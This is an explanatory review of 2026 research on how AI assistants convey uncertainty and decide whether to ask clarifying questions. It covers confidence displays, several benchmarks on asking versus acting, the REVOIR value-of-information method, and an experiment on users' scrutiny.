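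First-person doubt raised accuracy in Kim's experiment, but these scores did not. One possible reason is that people had become more sceptical by 2026. Without any warning, Kim's participants agreed with the AI 81% of the time and Villavicencio's 67%, so Villavicencio's study had less over-reliance to correct. Its groups of 48 people were also half the size of Kim's, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Each display also used a different method of estimating confidence, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the level of detail from that of the scores themselves.

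### What "85% confident" means to users

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight regular users of AI chatbots, aged 16 to 29, and showed them designs for a medical chatbot that labelled one answer 85% confident and another 30%. Their readings included:

- the chance that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is right
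- how much of the answer comes from the cited source
- a sign that the chatbot has already checked its answer

Several people switched between readings within one interview. The reading affects what the user does next. Someone who reads 85% as a probability should expect about one in seven such answers to be wrong, but someone who thinks it means the chatbot has already checked the answer has no reason to check again.

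The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. For health advice, 79% said it would be important to know when the chatbot was not confident. Yet asking a chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the ways they checked answers. They were much more likely to look things up online or read the sources.

In a third study, 5,151 people each judged one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers had a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or sources plus a sentence expressing high or low confidence. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62, a small difference for indicators as far apart as 85% and 30%. Most of the interviewees had preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", but the labels produced slightly more trust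 in the experiment.

The participants then learned whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average if it was and fell by 1.42 if it was not, and the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. Errors shown with high confidence damaged trust most, though the extra damage was small. Warren and colleagues conclude that chatbots should err on the side of stating too little confidence. That would protect the chatbot's reputation, but Kim's results show that people reject some right answers when they see a warning.

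Outside experiments, expressions of doubt seem to make little difference to what people type next. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges with ChatGPT and other chatbots and used a language model to classify the users' replies. After an answer that expressed uncertainty, the odds that the user asked for evidence or confirmation, rather than moving on, were 10% higher than after other answers, and the odds that the user disputed the answer were 4% higher. The assistants did not hedge at random, so the hedges may not have caused even these small differences. Users may also have checked answers elsewhere, which chat records don't show.

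### How often a warning has to be right

Kim's random warnings didn't lower overall accuracy because the AI was wrong so often. Most assistants are right much more often, so their warnings would need to pick out errors. The experiment's figures give a rough idea of how well they would need to do this.

A first-person warning on a wrong answer raised the share of people who got the question right by 8.4 percentage points, and one on a right answer lowered it by 3.0. Let *w* be the share of warnings that appear on wrong answers. The warnings improve accuracy if

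8.4*w* > 3.0(1 − *w*),

which means that *w* has to be above 26%. For impersonal warnings the gain was 15.2 points and the loss 11.7, so *w* has to be above 43%. In the experiment *w* was 50%, enough for either wording.

Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and puts first-person warnings on 1,000 answers at random. The warnings lead users to correct 8 more of the roughly 100 wrong answers, but also to reject 27 more of the 900 or so right ones, so they cause 19 extra mistakes. With impersonal wording, they would cause about 90. To reduce mistakes overall, this assistant would have to put first-person warnings on wrong answers more than three times as often as on right ones, or impersonal warnings about seven times as often.

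Some current models could meet the lower standard. In Sánchez's easier test with financial documents, Claude Fable 5 stated less than 90% confidence in 26 answers, and 8 of those (31%) were wrong. That error rate is just about high enough to justify adding a warning with the first-person wording, but not with the impersonal one. In the harder test, four of GPT-5.6 Sol's five low-confidence answers were wrong, so warnings on those five would have been reliable, but its other 22 errors would have had no warning.

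These thresholds are approximate because they come from small differences in one experiment. They also treat accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. If accepting a wrong drug dose is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, a first-person warning is worthwhile even if only about 4% of the flagged answers are wrong.

A warning that doesn't track errors makes people trust answers less without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made people less confident in answers and less likely to accept them, but did not improve accuracy. Users might learn to disregard such warnings if they found out which answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance to match an assistant's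 reliability when the researchers told them the correct answers. Chatbot users often get no such feedback, so they have little chance to learn how reliable a warning is.

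## Whether models ask when they are unsure: three tests from 2026

An assistant that is unsure can ask the user a question instead of answering with a warning. This helps only if it asks in the cases it would otherwise get wrong. Three tests from 2026 examined whether models do this. In one, models matched a description to a picture. In another, they placed puzzle pieces by following a person's instructions. In the third, agents did shopping and household tasks, and half of the requests were incomplete.

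### Picking a grid or asking

*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) tests models with a picture-matching game. The model sees three grids of nine coloured squares and a person's description of one of them, such as "Bottom left is bright pink", and has to pick the grid the person meant. The researchers ran the same rounds under two sets of instructions. Under the first, the model had to pick a grid, and the researchers took the most common of five answers. Under the second, it had to ask a question if it was uncertain. Comparing the two shows whether the model asked about the rounds it would otherwise have got wrong.

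| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when it had to answer every round | 91% | 77% |
| Share of rounds it asked about | 13% | 24% |
| Accuracy on the rounds it chose to answer | 94% | 73% |
| Accuracy on the rounds it asked about, when it had to answer them | 71% | 78% |

GPT-5-mini tended to ask about rounds where it was more likely to be wrong. Out of 100 rounds, it would ask about 13, including about four of the nine it would otherwise have got wrong. If the user's reply always fixes the error, these questions are worthwhile when an error is more than about three and a half times as bad as having to ask a question. Asking about randomly chosen rounds would be worthwhile only if an error were 11 times as bad.

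Qwen, an open model, did no better than if it had asked at random. On the full set of 197 games, which the researchers ran only with the Qwen models, it was slightly better at choosing when to ask. When it had to answer, it was right in 63% of the rounds it asked about, compared with 71% of all rounds. A smaller Qwen model almost never asked, although it got nearly half the rounds wrong.

One of the researchers then answered all 116 of the larger Qwen model's questions and judged only 42% of them relevant to the task. In one round, for example, Qwen just asked which grid the speaker was referring to. When a question didn't help, the researcher reworded the original description to make it clearer.

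Her answers did not improve Qwen's results. It got 90 of the 116 rounds right without asking and 86 with her help, gaining three where the grids were most alike and losing seven elsewhere. The net loss of four could be chance. Poor answers are an unlikely explanation, because she knew both the game and the correct grid. The researchers did not test whether answers would help GPT-5-mini, whose questions were better placed.

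### Placing puzzle pieces

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a harder task, in which a person who can see a target pattern tells a model which pieces to place. The model chooses from 24 pieces, many of them similar. The researchers replayed recorded conversations to three models, one instruction at a time, and showed the models the pieces either as pictures or as text.

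| | Asked a question, pictures | Asked a question, text | Placements that were wrong, pictures | Placements that were wrong, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% | 47% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% | 33% | 30% |

All three models made far more errors than they asked questions, except for GPT-5 with text. To test whether the models asked on difficult turns, the researchers checked whether the model in the original recordings had placed the right piece on those turns. With pictures, GPT-5 asked on 22% of the turns where that model had placed the wrong piece and 11% of those where it had placed the right one (*p* = 0.020). The other five comparisons showed no significant difference. In six comparisons, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about one time in nine, so the evidence that GPT-5 asks more often on difficult turns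 is modest. GPT-5 also did not ask on 80 of the 103 turns that the original model got wrong. The measure is indirect, because GPT-5 might have got some of those turns right.

The models noticed vague wording much more readily than similar pieces. The researchers made the instructions vaguer in steps, from a full description down to "Place the next piece." With each step, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 became more than 20 percentage points less likely to place a piece, and all three models reported more uncertainty about which piece to choose. The researchers then kept the instruction fixed and added pieces that looked like the target. Accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step, but the models kept placing pieces almost as often, and their reported uncertainty rose only about a fifth as much as it had with vaguer wording. They often switched to a look-alike and were nearly as confident in it as they had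 been in the right piece.

An assistant asked to move a meeting with Sam faces the same difficulty. The request looks complete, and it is ambiguous only because the calendar includes two people named Sam.

Nobody answered the models' questions in these replays, but the researchers tested how people react when a model expresses doubt. They asked 210 people to judge recorded placements, about 36% of which were right. One group saw the board and the original message. The other four groups could not see the board, and each got one of the following kinds of message.

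| Message from the model | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and doubt on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and doubt wherever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |

Expressions of doubt worked well when the researchers added them only to wrong placements, which they could do because they knew the answers. When the model's own uncertainty determined where they appeared, 69% fell on wrong placements, barely more than the 64% expected by chance. People then rejected more correct placements but did not accept significantly fewer wrong ones than with the description alone.

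### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the request

A model may doubt a fact, its ability to do the task, or what the user wants. A single confidence score combines all three, but asking the user normally resolves only the last. Suppose a user asks who the female singer on "Gimme Shelter" was. Merry Clayton sang on the recording and Lisa Fischer on tour, and the user can say which version they meant. But if the model can't recall who sang on the recording, asking won't help, because the user presumably doesn't know either. The model should look it up or say it doesn't know.

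Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates these doubts by having an agent write out two scores at every step. Before it chooses an action, it rates its *request uncertainty* on a scale with three fixed points:

- *0:* the request settles every detail, so there is exactly one correct solution.
- *0.5:* the request leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has a preference.
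- *1:* critical details are missing, and many interpretations are equally valid.

If the score is 0.5 or more, the prompt tells the agent to ask. After choosing an action, the agent also states its confidence that the action will bring it closer to finishing the task.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a shirt for under $30 (the scores in this example are invented). The agent plans to search the shop for shirts and is 95% confident in that step, since a search is an obvious way to start. If it had only this score, it would go ahead and might buy the wrong size. But the request doesn't mention size, colour or material, so the agent also rates request uncertainty at 1 and asks the user.

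The user replies that they want a white linen shirt in medium, and request uncertainty drops to 0. The search finds one white shirt in that size, but the listing doesn't give the material, so the agent is only 40% confident that buying it is right. An agent with a single score might ask the user again, even though the request is already clear. An agent with two scores can tell that the uncertainty comes from the listing rather than the request, so it can open the product page, keep looking or report that it found no match. Neither score measures whether the user's answer would change the result. A method called REVOIR tries to estimate this.

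### How well the separate score worked

Matsnev tested the two scores with five models, including GPT-5.1, on simulated shopping and household tasks. In half of the tasks, he removed details from the request, leaving, for example, "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about a shortened request, it received the full one. He compared the two scores with a single confidence score, including a version in which the agent could also see its earlier scores.

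The main measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of incomplete requests that the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were about incomplete requests. The table shows averages over the five models, along with the F1 of an agent that always asks.

| | Single score | Single score, earlier ones visible | Two scores | Always asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, household | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
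| F1, shopping | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Tasks completed, household | 41% | 41% | 37% | – |
| Tasks completed, shopping | 10% | 8% | 10% | – |

On household tasks, using the two scores raised F1 by 73% over the plain single score and by 36% over the version with earlier scores visible. But the result was only about as good as always asking, and on shopping tasks it was much worse. F1 favors an agent that always asks, because it doesn't count the complete requests that an agent correctly leaves alone. A fairer measure is how often the agent correctly chose whether to ask. With the two scores, it did so 68% of the time on household tasks, compared with 50% for always asking. On shopping tasks it did so 49% of the time, no better than chance.

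DeepSeek-v3.2's results on shopping tasks suggest that a single score can lead a model to ask about the wrong requests. With one score, it asked questions on 5 of the 50 incomplete requests and 31 of the 50 complete ones. Complete requests are harder to fulfil because the product has to match every detail, so the model may have asked because it couldn't find a match. With two scores, it asked questions on 35 of the incomplete requests, but also on 29 of the complete ones. GPT-5.1 hardly improved on the shopping tasks, and even with two scores it asked questions on only one in ten incomplete requests.

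Asking about more of the incomplete requests did not increase task completion, either. Across Matsnev's five sets of tasks, three of which had no deliberate gaps, average completion fell from 28.6% with the plain single score to 27.0% with two scores. He suggests the agent spent effort considering whether the request was complete and had less left for the task itself.

### Whether to ask or decline

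In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two kinds of doubt without asking the model for a confidence score. In their method, *belief-augmented generation*, the model answers a question ten times, then reads its ten answers and decides what to do. If the answers agree, it should answer. If they fit different interpretations of the question, it should ask the user which one they meant. If they contradict each other on the facts, it should decline to answer.

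The researchers tested six models on 1,832 real Google searches, more than half of them ambiguous, and used another model to simulate the user. By default, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 3% of the questions. Belief-augmented generation, with a second round of ten answers after the user's reply, raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 percentage points when each model used its best prompt. But this accuracy figure excludes questions a model declined, and most of the gain for the two Qwen3 models came from declining.

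The following figures show which questions two of the models chose to answer, ask about or decline. Accuracy here is how often the model was right when it simply answered.

| | Answered | Asked about | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, accuracy | 69% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen3-14B, ambiguous questions | 54% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy | 67% | 34% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ambiguous questions | 54% | 64% | 45% |

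Reading their own answers helped the models identify questions they were likely to get wrong, but helped much less with deciding whether to ask or decline. The questions Qwen asked about were only slightly more likely to be ambiguous than the ones it declined. Seeing its ten earlier answers seems to have made Gemini worse at choosing between asking and declining. When it saw them, 64% of the questions it asked about were ambiguous, compared with 77% when it had the same three options but did not see them.

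One reason is that models sometimes mistake differences among their own guesses for ambiguity in the question. If the ten answers name different actors for the same role, a model may ask which film adaptation the user means, even though there is only one.

Baan and colleagues give four conditions under which a clarifying question is ideal:

1. The model would have been wrong if it had answered directly.
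2. The question is relevant, and the user can answer it.
3. The model could not have found the right answer without the user's reply, for example by looking it up.
4. The model knows the answer to the clarified question.

The fourth condition often isn't met. When the researchers replaced each ambiguous question with a clarified version, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose only from 40% to 43%, because it often lacked the knowledge to answer that version either. Gemini's rose from 59% to 69%. Clarifying questions therefore help more when a model has broad knowledge, while a model with large gaps is often better off declining or looking things up.

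### Newer agents and unnoticed gaps

Some models ask much more often than others. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that on office tasks with missing information, GPT-5.2 asked the user a question in 52 of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Some newer agents ask often, but many of their questions aren't about what the user left out. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, had nine models carry out tasks on websites for simulated users, who phrased each task in their own words and sometimes omitted details. GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23% of tasks that involved finding information and 54% of those that involved an action, such as making a booking. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 12% and 49%, respectively. Of the 609 questions from all nine models, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about one the user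 had already stated, and 23% were about neither. Some of the questions about stated requirements may still have been useful, because many users had asked to review an action before the agent took it, and in those cases the agents mostly asked for confirmation.

Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't improve its average completion score for these simulated users. The score went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could be chance. Real users might have helped more than the simulated ones, who often invented details that weren't part of the task.

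Agents do much better when they don't have to recognise what information is missing. With full information, the models in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) solved 64% to 88% of software tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask a human for the missing information, the best model solved 12%.

The hardest gaps to notice may be restrictions that the user forgot to mention. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks in which the goal, the background information or the restrictions were unclear or missing. When the restrictions were unclear or missing, agents' completion rate was only 2 percentage points lower than with full instructions, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 points. The researchers estimate that answering the questions agents did ask could allow much of the unfinished work to be completed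 but would not prevent most of these violations. If an agent doesn't suspect that a restriction exists, even a well-calibrated score for the doubts it does have won't prompt it to ask about that restriction.

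## REVOIR: asking only when the answer would change the result

An assistant can be very unsure what a user means and still have no reason to ask. Suppose a user types "Move my meeting with Sam to Thursday", and the calendar has two Sams who both attend the same meeting. The assistant may give each Sam a 50% chance, far below any sensible confidence threshold, but it would move the same meeting either way, so asking "Which Sam?" would only waste the user's time.

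REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning) is a method that estimates how much the user's reply would improve the result and asks only if the improvement outweighs the trouble of asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published it in September 2026 and tested it on ambiguous questions and household tasks.

### Why a fixed threshold can mislead

A fixed confidence threshold also doesn't account for how much is at stake. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models guess an animal or diagnose a disease by asking yes-or-no questions. The right animal earned 1 point, the right diagnosis earned 10, and in their main example each question deducted 0.05. In one animal game, the model's confidence reached 55% after eight questions and 90% after 17. The model lost 0.45 points by asking the last nine questions, but the 35-percentage-point rise in confidence was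 worth only 0.35 points, since a right answer earned 1. In a diagnosis, the same rise would be worth 3.5 points.

Dong and colleagues' method, a simpler relative of REVOIR, stopped after about eight questions in the animal game and named the right animal. In a diagnosis, it asked about 13 questions and found the right disease, whereas an assistant with a 90% threshold would have stopped after nine with the wrong one. The researchers picked these two cases as illustrations, but their wider results also show that no single threshold suits every situation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 90% threshold did best among the simpler rules when each question lost the assistant 0.01 or 0.02 points, and a 50% threshold did best when it lost 0.10. When each question lost 0.20 points, it was best not to ask any.

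The value-of-information method beat all of these rules when the penalty per question was small, but not at the two highest penalties. At a penalty of 0.20, it lost points overall, so never asking would have been better. It probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

Telling an agent to ask only about its own assumptions doesn't solve the problem either. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes an engineering agent that turns a written brief into a design specification. When the agent could ask questions, it corrected all six of its remaining misreadings but also asked 45 questions about complete briefs. When the researchers limited its questions to details it had labelled as assumptions, the needless questions stopped, but three designs that had been right became wrong. The agent had labelled the relevant details as assumptions but didn't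 ask about them.

### How REVOIR decides

REVOIR uses a language model to imagine what would happen if it asked. In the test on ambiguous questions, it works like this:

1. The model lists up to five things the user might mean. It scores how well each one fits the conversation, and the scores become weights that add up to 1.
2. It drafts an answer and rates how well that answer would serve each possible intent. The weighted average of the ratings, minus any cost, is the value of acting now.
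3. It drafts five clarifying questions. For each question, it writes the reply that a user with each intent would give.
4. After each imagined reply, it updates the weights, drafts a new answer and rates that. The weighted average of these ratings, minus the cost of the exchange, is the value of asking.
5. If the best question has a higher value than acting now, REVOIR asks it, and starts again from the first step with the user's real reply. Otherwise it answers.

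In symbols, let *wₙ* be the weight of intent *n*, and let *G*(*a*, *n*) be the reward that action *a* earns if the user meant *n*. Acting now is worth

*V*(act) = Σ *wₙ* × *G*(*a*, *n*) − *C*(*a*),

where *C*(*a*) is what the action costs the user, such as the time to read a long answer. Let *Vₙ* be the value of the best action after the reply that a user with intent *n* would give. Asking question *q* is worth

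*V*(ask) = Σ *wₙ* × *Vₙ* − *C*(*q*),

where *C*(*q*) covers both reading the question and writing the reply. REVOIR asks if *V*(ask) > *V*(act). In other words, it asks when it expects the reply to improve the result by more than the exchange costs.

One of the test questions was "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose the assistant gives the 1947 film a weight of 0.6 and the remake 0.4 (these numbers are invented), and it can name only one actor. It scores 1 for the right name and 0 for the wrong one.

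If the assistant answers "Edmund Gwenn" at once, the expected reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If it first asks which film the user means, it will name the right actor either way and get a reward of 1, minus a penalty for the extra exchange. With a penalty of 0.1, asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If the user is driving and the penalty is 0.5, asking is worth only 0.5, so the assistant should answer. The weights are the same in both cases, so a rule based on confidence alone would make the same choice in both.

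When the two Sams attend the same meeting, moving it scores 1 whichever Sam the user meant. The user's answer can't raise that score, so the assistant shouldn't ask if there is even a small penalty for asking.

REVOIR also differs from methods that choose questions by *information gain*, the amount a reply is expected to reduce the assistant's uncertainty. "Which Sam?" scores very high on this measure because the reply settles which of two equally likely people the user means. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested how much this difference matters by building a version of REVOIR that used information gain instead of reward.

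### When the user can correct a mistake

When an assistant answers too soon, the user can often correct it by replying, "No, I meant the remake." REVOIR accounts for this by adding a term to the value of acting: the chance of a correction multiplied by the value of the second attempt, minus a penalty for the correction. It takes the chance of a correction to be 1 minus the largest weight.

In the film example, that chance is 0.4. If having to correct the assistant lowers the value to the user by 0.1, the same as answering a question, acting first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96. Asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant should now answer at once. Acting first scores higher because only users whom the assistant has misunderstood need to correct it, whereas every user would have to answer a question.

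Acting first can lose this advantage if the mistake itself does harm. If a wrong action also did 0.2 points of damage, as an email to the wrong person might, acting first would be worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.2) = 0.88, and asking would be slightly better. This is much the same comparison as in the basic threshold rule, if the loss from an error is taken to be the damage plus the effort of correcting it.

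Acting first also relies on the user noticing the mistake. If users correct only half of the wrong answers, acting first in the film example is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.78, well below the value of asking. Acting first is better only if users correct more than 83% of the wrong answers. Callers to the RoomLine booking service corrected 48% of wrong values immediately after an implicit confirmation, though many of the errors they ignored did not matter to them.

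### Results on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on 200 ambiguous questions, most of them with several possible meanings. One language model played the user and, in a separate role, graded answers from 0 to 1. In some runs the first answer ended the conversation, and in others the simulated user could correct it. They mainly compared REVOIR with ReAct, a common way of running agents in which the model writes a line of reasoning before each step and decides whether to ask the user.

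These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The "low" and "high" limits are the number of words a message can contain before REVOIR starts to penalize it.

| | Questions, no corrections | Score | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, low limit | 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR, high limit | 5.2 | 0.55 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.57 |
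| Information gain, high limit | 8.2 | 0.53 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

The differences in score are small, but there was little room for improvement. The model scored 0.49 when it answered without asking, and only 0.62 when the researchers showed it the correct answer and had it reply in its own words. REVOIR's main advantage was reaching about the same score as the others with fewer questions. With the low limit, it nearly matched ReAct while asking half as many questions.

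When corrections were possible, REVOIR with the high limit asked fewer than half as many questions, and the total of questions and corrections fell from 5.2 to 3.6. ReAct asked more questions, although it was told it could answer sooner and rely on corrections. With the low limit, REVOIR's total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, because it already asked so few questions that the corrections outnumbered the questions it avoided.

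A different method might have done best with a more patient simulated user, and real people might not correct mistakes as reliably. To check this, the researchers had volunteers read recorded conversations and say whether, as the user, they would have been satisfied with the final answer. The volunteers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected, and six of those 10 conflicted with the user's intended meaning. Real users may therefore let more mistakes pass than the simulated user did, in which case acting first would work less well in practice than it did in these tests.

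A third option is to cover several meanings in one answer. When asked about Santa, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from the 1947 and 1994 films and from three television versions. When it used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. The grader didn't deduct points for length or for including meanings the user didn't care about, so the scores probably overstate how good long answers are. Still, a user can read two names faster than they can answer a question. This option doesn't work for an agent that has to move one meeting or buy one shirt.

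### Results on household tasks

In the second test, a simulated household robot prepared breakfast for people with preferences it had not been told, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score was the share of a person's preferences that the finished meal satisfied. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B, a larger open model. The researchers took the other methods' results from an earlier paper.

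| | Preferences satisfied, familiar people | Preferences satisfied, new people | Questions per task, new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28% | 29% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36% | 37% | 2.4 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 44% | 43% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 52% | 51% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 52% | 50% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 59% | 56% | 2.0 |
| Told all the preferences | 66% | 66% | 0 |

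With examples of other people's preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 43% to 44% for the fine-tuned model, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did five to seven percentage points better than always asking. The 59% is slightly inflated because the examples for "familiar" people included their own preferences, so the result for new people is a fairer measure.

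REVOIR's lead over always asking depends on the examples and on how it keeps track of what it has learned. Without examples, it only matched always asking, though with a tenth of the questions. The results in the table come from a version with a separate probability for each preference, so a reply about milk need not change its estimate for drinks. Another version gave weights to complete lists of preferences. Without examples, its satisfaction rate was only 33% to 36%, no better than ReAct's. The model therefore needed a good description of what the user might want, as well as a way to compare the value of asking and acting.

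### Why more reasoning can mean fewer questions

Longer reasoning does not seem to lead a model to make this comparison without being told how. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort and found that it asked very few questions at any level above "low". Its answers improved only a little with more effort, and not steadily. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer, not to consider whether they had understood the question.

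Longer reasoning may also make a model overconfident. In one example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, considered a few possibilities at low effort and then declined to answer. At higher effort, it kept searching its memory and settled on an answer without good grounds. On a set of short factual questions, false answers first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort but 17% of the way through at high effort, which left the model more time to find reasons for an answer it had already made up.

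The pattern does not hold for every model. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, found that Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, was better at detecting ambiguity at high effort than at medium. But even at their highest settings, the models in this test asked too few questions. The 211 search tasks contained 463 deliberate ambiguities, about 2.2 each, but Doubao asked 0.84 questions per task, Claude Opus 4.7 0.58 and Qwen3.6-Max 0.07. Models often kept searching when only the user could have resolved the ambiguity, and this did worse than guessing.

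A reminder that the request might be ambiguous raised average accuracy across ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%. But Claude Opus 4.7 asked questions nearly twice as often with the reminder, and its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%.

### Costs, replies and computing time

REVOIR can only account for penalties that someone has specified. In the test on ambiguous questions, a message carried no penalty up to a set number of words, and the penalty then rose with each extra word. For the household tasks, the researchers set the penalty for a question at 0.0005, so a question was worth asking if it raised the share of satisfied preferences by 0.05 percentage points. They didn't base either penalty on measurements of how much questions bother people. Dong and colleagues applied the same penalty to every question, although the tenth question a user receives is probably more annoying than the first.

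The household robot stopped after about two questions even with that very small penalty for asking, and still scored seven to ten points below the version that knew all the preferences. One possible reason is that REVOIR looks only one question ahead. Suppose a restaurant booking is useful only if both the day and the time are right. Learning just one of them may hardly improve the result, so REVOIR could ask neither question even when asking both would be well worth it.

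REVOIR also has to predict what users will say, and real replies can be unhelpful. When the simulated user gave unhelpful replies to a fifth of the questions, such as "Just go with your best guess", REVOIR still had the highest scores in the runs without corrections. A misleading reply is probably worse than an unhelpful one. In Li and colleagues' tests of agents on website tasks, 9% of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task. Runs with such an answer averaged a score of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others, though some of that gap may be because those tasks were harder.

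Finally, simulating all these replies takes computing time. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR processed between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens per question, depending on the word limit, while ReAct processed 2,600. The extra computation may be worthwhile to avoid a bad purchase, but for a trivial request the user might wait longer for REVOIR to run than it would take to answer the question.

### How many times to confirm

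By the same reasoning, asking "Are you sure?" again is worthwhile only if the answer is likely enough to change what the assistant does. Heitzig and Potham (2026) work this out for a simple case in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, as part of a proposal for AI systems that preserve people's ability to achieve their goals.

A person wants a robot to do either A or B. They give an order and then confirm it a fixed number of times. At each step they may slip and indicate the wrong option, with probability *ε*. If all their replies agree, the robot acts, and a wrong action is final. If the replies disagree, the whole round starts again. Each step also multiplies the value of getting the right result by a discount factor *γ*, because people prefer not to wait. With *k* steps per round, meaning one order and *k* − 1 confirmations, the value is

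*V* = *γᵏ*(1 − *ε*)*ᵏ* / (1 − *γᵏ*(1 − (1 − *ε*)*ᵏ* − *εᵏ*)).

The top line is the value of a round in which every reply is right. Dividing by the bottom line allows for rounds that end in disagreement and have to be repeated. With a 10% chance of a slip and a discount of 1% per step, the results are:

| Confirmations | Chance of a wrong action | Average number of steps | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
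| None | 10% | 1.0 | 0.891 |
| One | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| Two | 0.14% | 4.1 | 0.958 |

The first confirmation prevents nearly nine wrong actions in 100 and adds about one and a half steps. The second prevents only one more and adds a further 1.7 steps, which slightly outweigh the benefit. If people slipped only 1% of the time, even the first confirmation would be slightly worse than acting on the order at once, with a value of 0.9796 compared with 0.9801.

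Heitzig and Potham's 10% refers to the person's own slips, but the calculation would be the same for an assistant that misheard one reply in ten at random. It assumes that each error is independent of the last. But speech recognisers make more errors just after an earlier one, and the errors of a user who approves requests out of habit aren't independent either. If someone who gave the wrong order always confirmed it, one confirmation would lower the value from 0.891 to 0.882, because it would add a step without catching any errors.

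## An experiment on what clarifying questions do to users' scrutiny

REVOIR measures a question's value by how much the user's reply is likely to improve the assistant's answer. But users who reply to a question and then see their wishes reflected in the answer may check it less carefully and miss a mistake they would otherwise have caught.

In *Is That Clear?*, Chengbo Zheng and colleagues tested how clarifying questions affect users' scrutiny in an online experiment with 180 people. Half answered two clarifying questions before they saw an assistant's answer, and the other half saw the answer straight away. In both groups, two of every three answers broke a written requirement that participants had in front of them.

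### The smart lock and the other decisions

Each participant made three everyday decisions from a set of six: buying earbuds for cycling, getting a smart lock, planning a trip to New York, renting a flat in Chicago, buying a car and booking a group dinner. Every decision had three parts, and each part had one fixed requirement and one preference that the assistant could ask about. These were the parts for the smart lock:

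| | Requirement | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | The quoted package includes a keypad | Replace the deadbolt or keep it? |
| Installation | The lock is in place within one week | Fit it yourself or pay someone? |
| Access | A neighbour can get in on 11 days to look after the cat | Leave access on throughout or approve each visit? |

Participants read the requirements, which stayed on the screen, and sent a request that the researchers had written. In the group with questions, the assistant then asked about two of the three preferences. Every option had a drawback, so neither choice was wrong. For example, people who fitted the lock themselves would avoid a charge but would have to deal with the door if it stuck.

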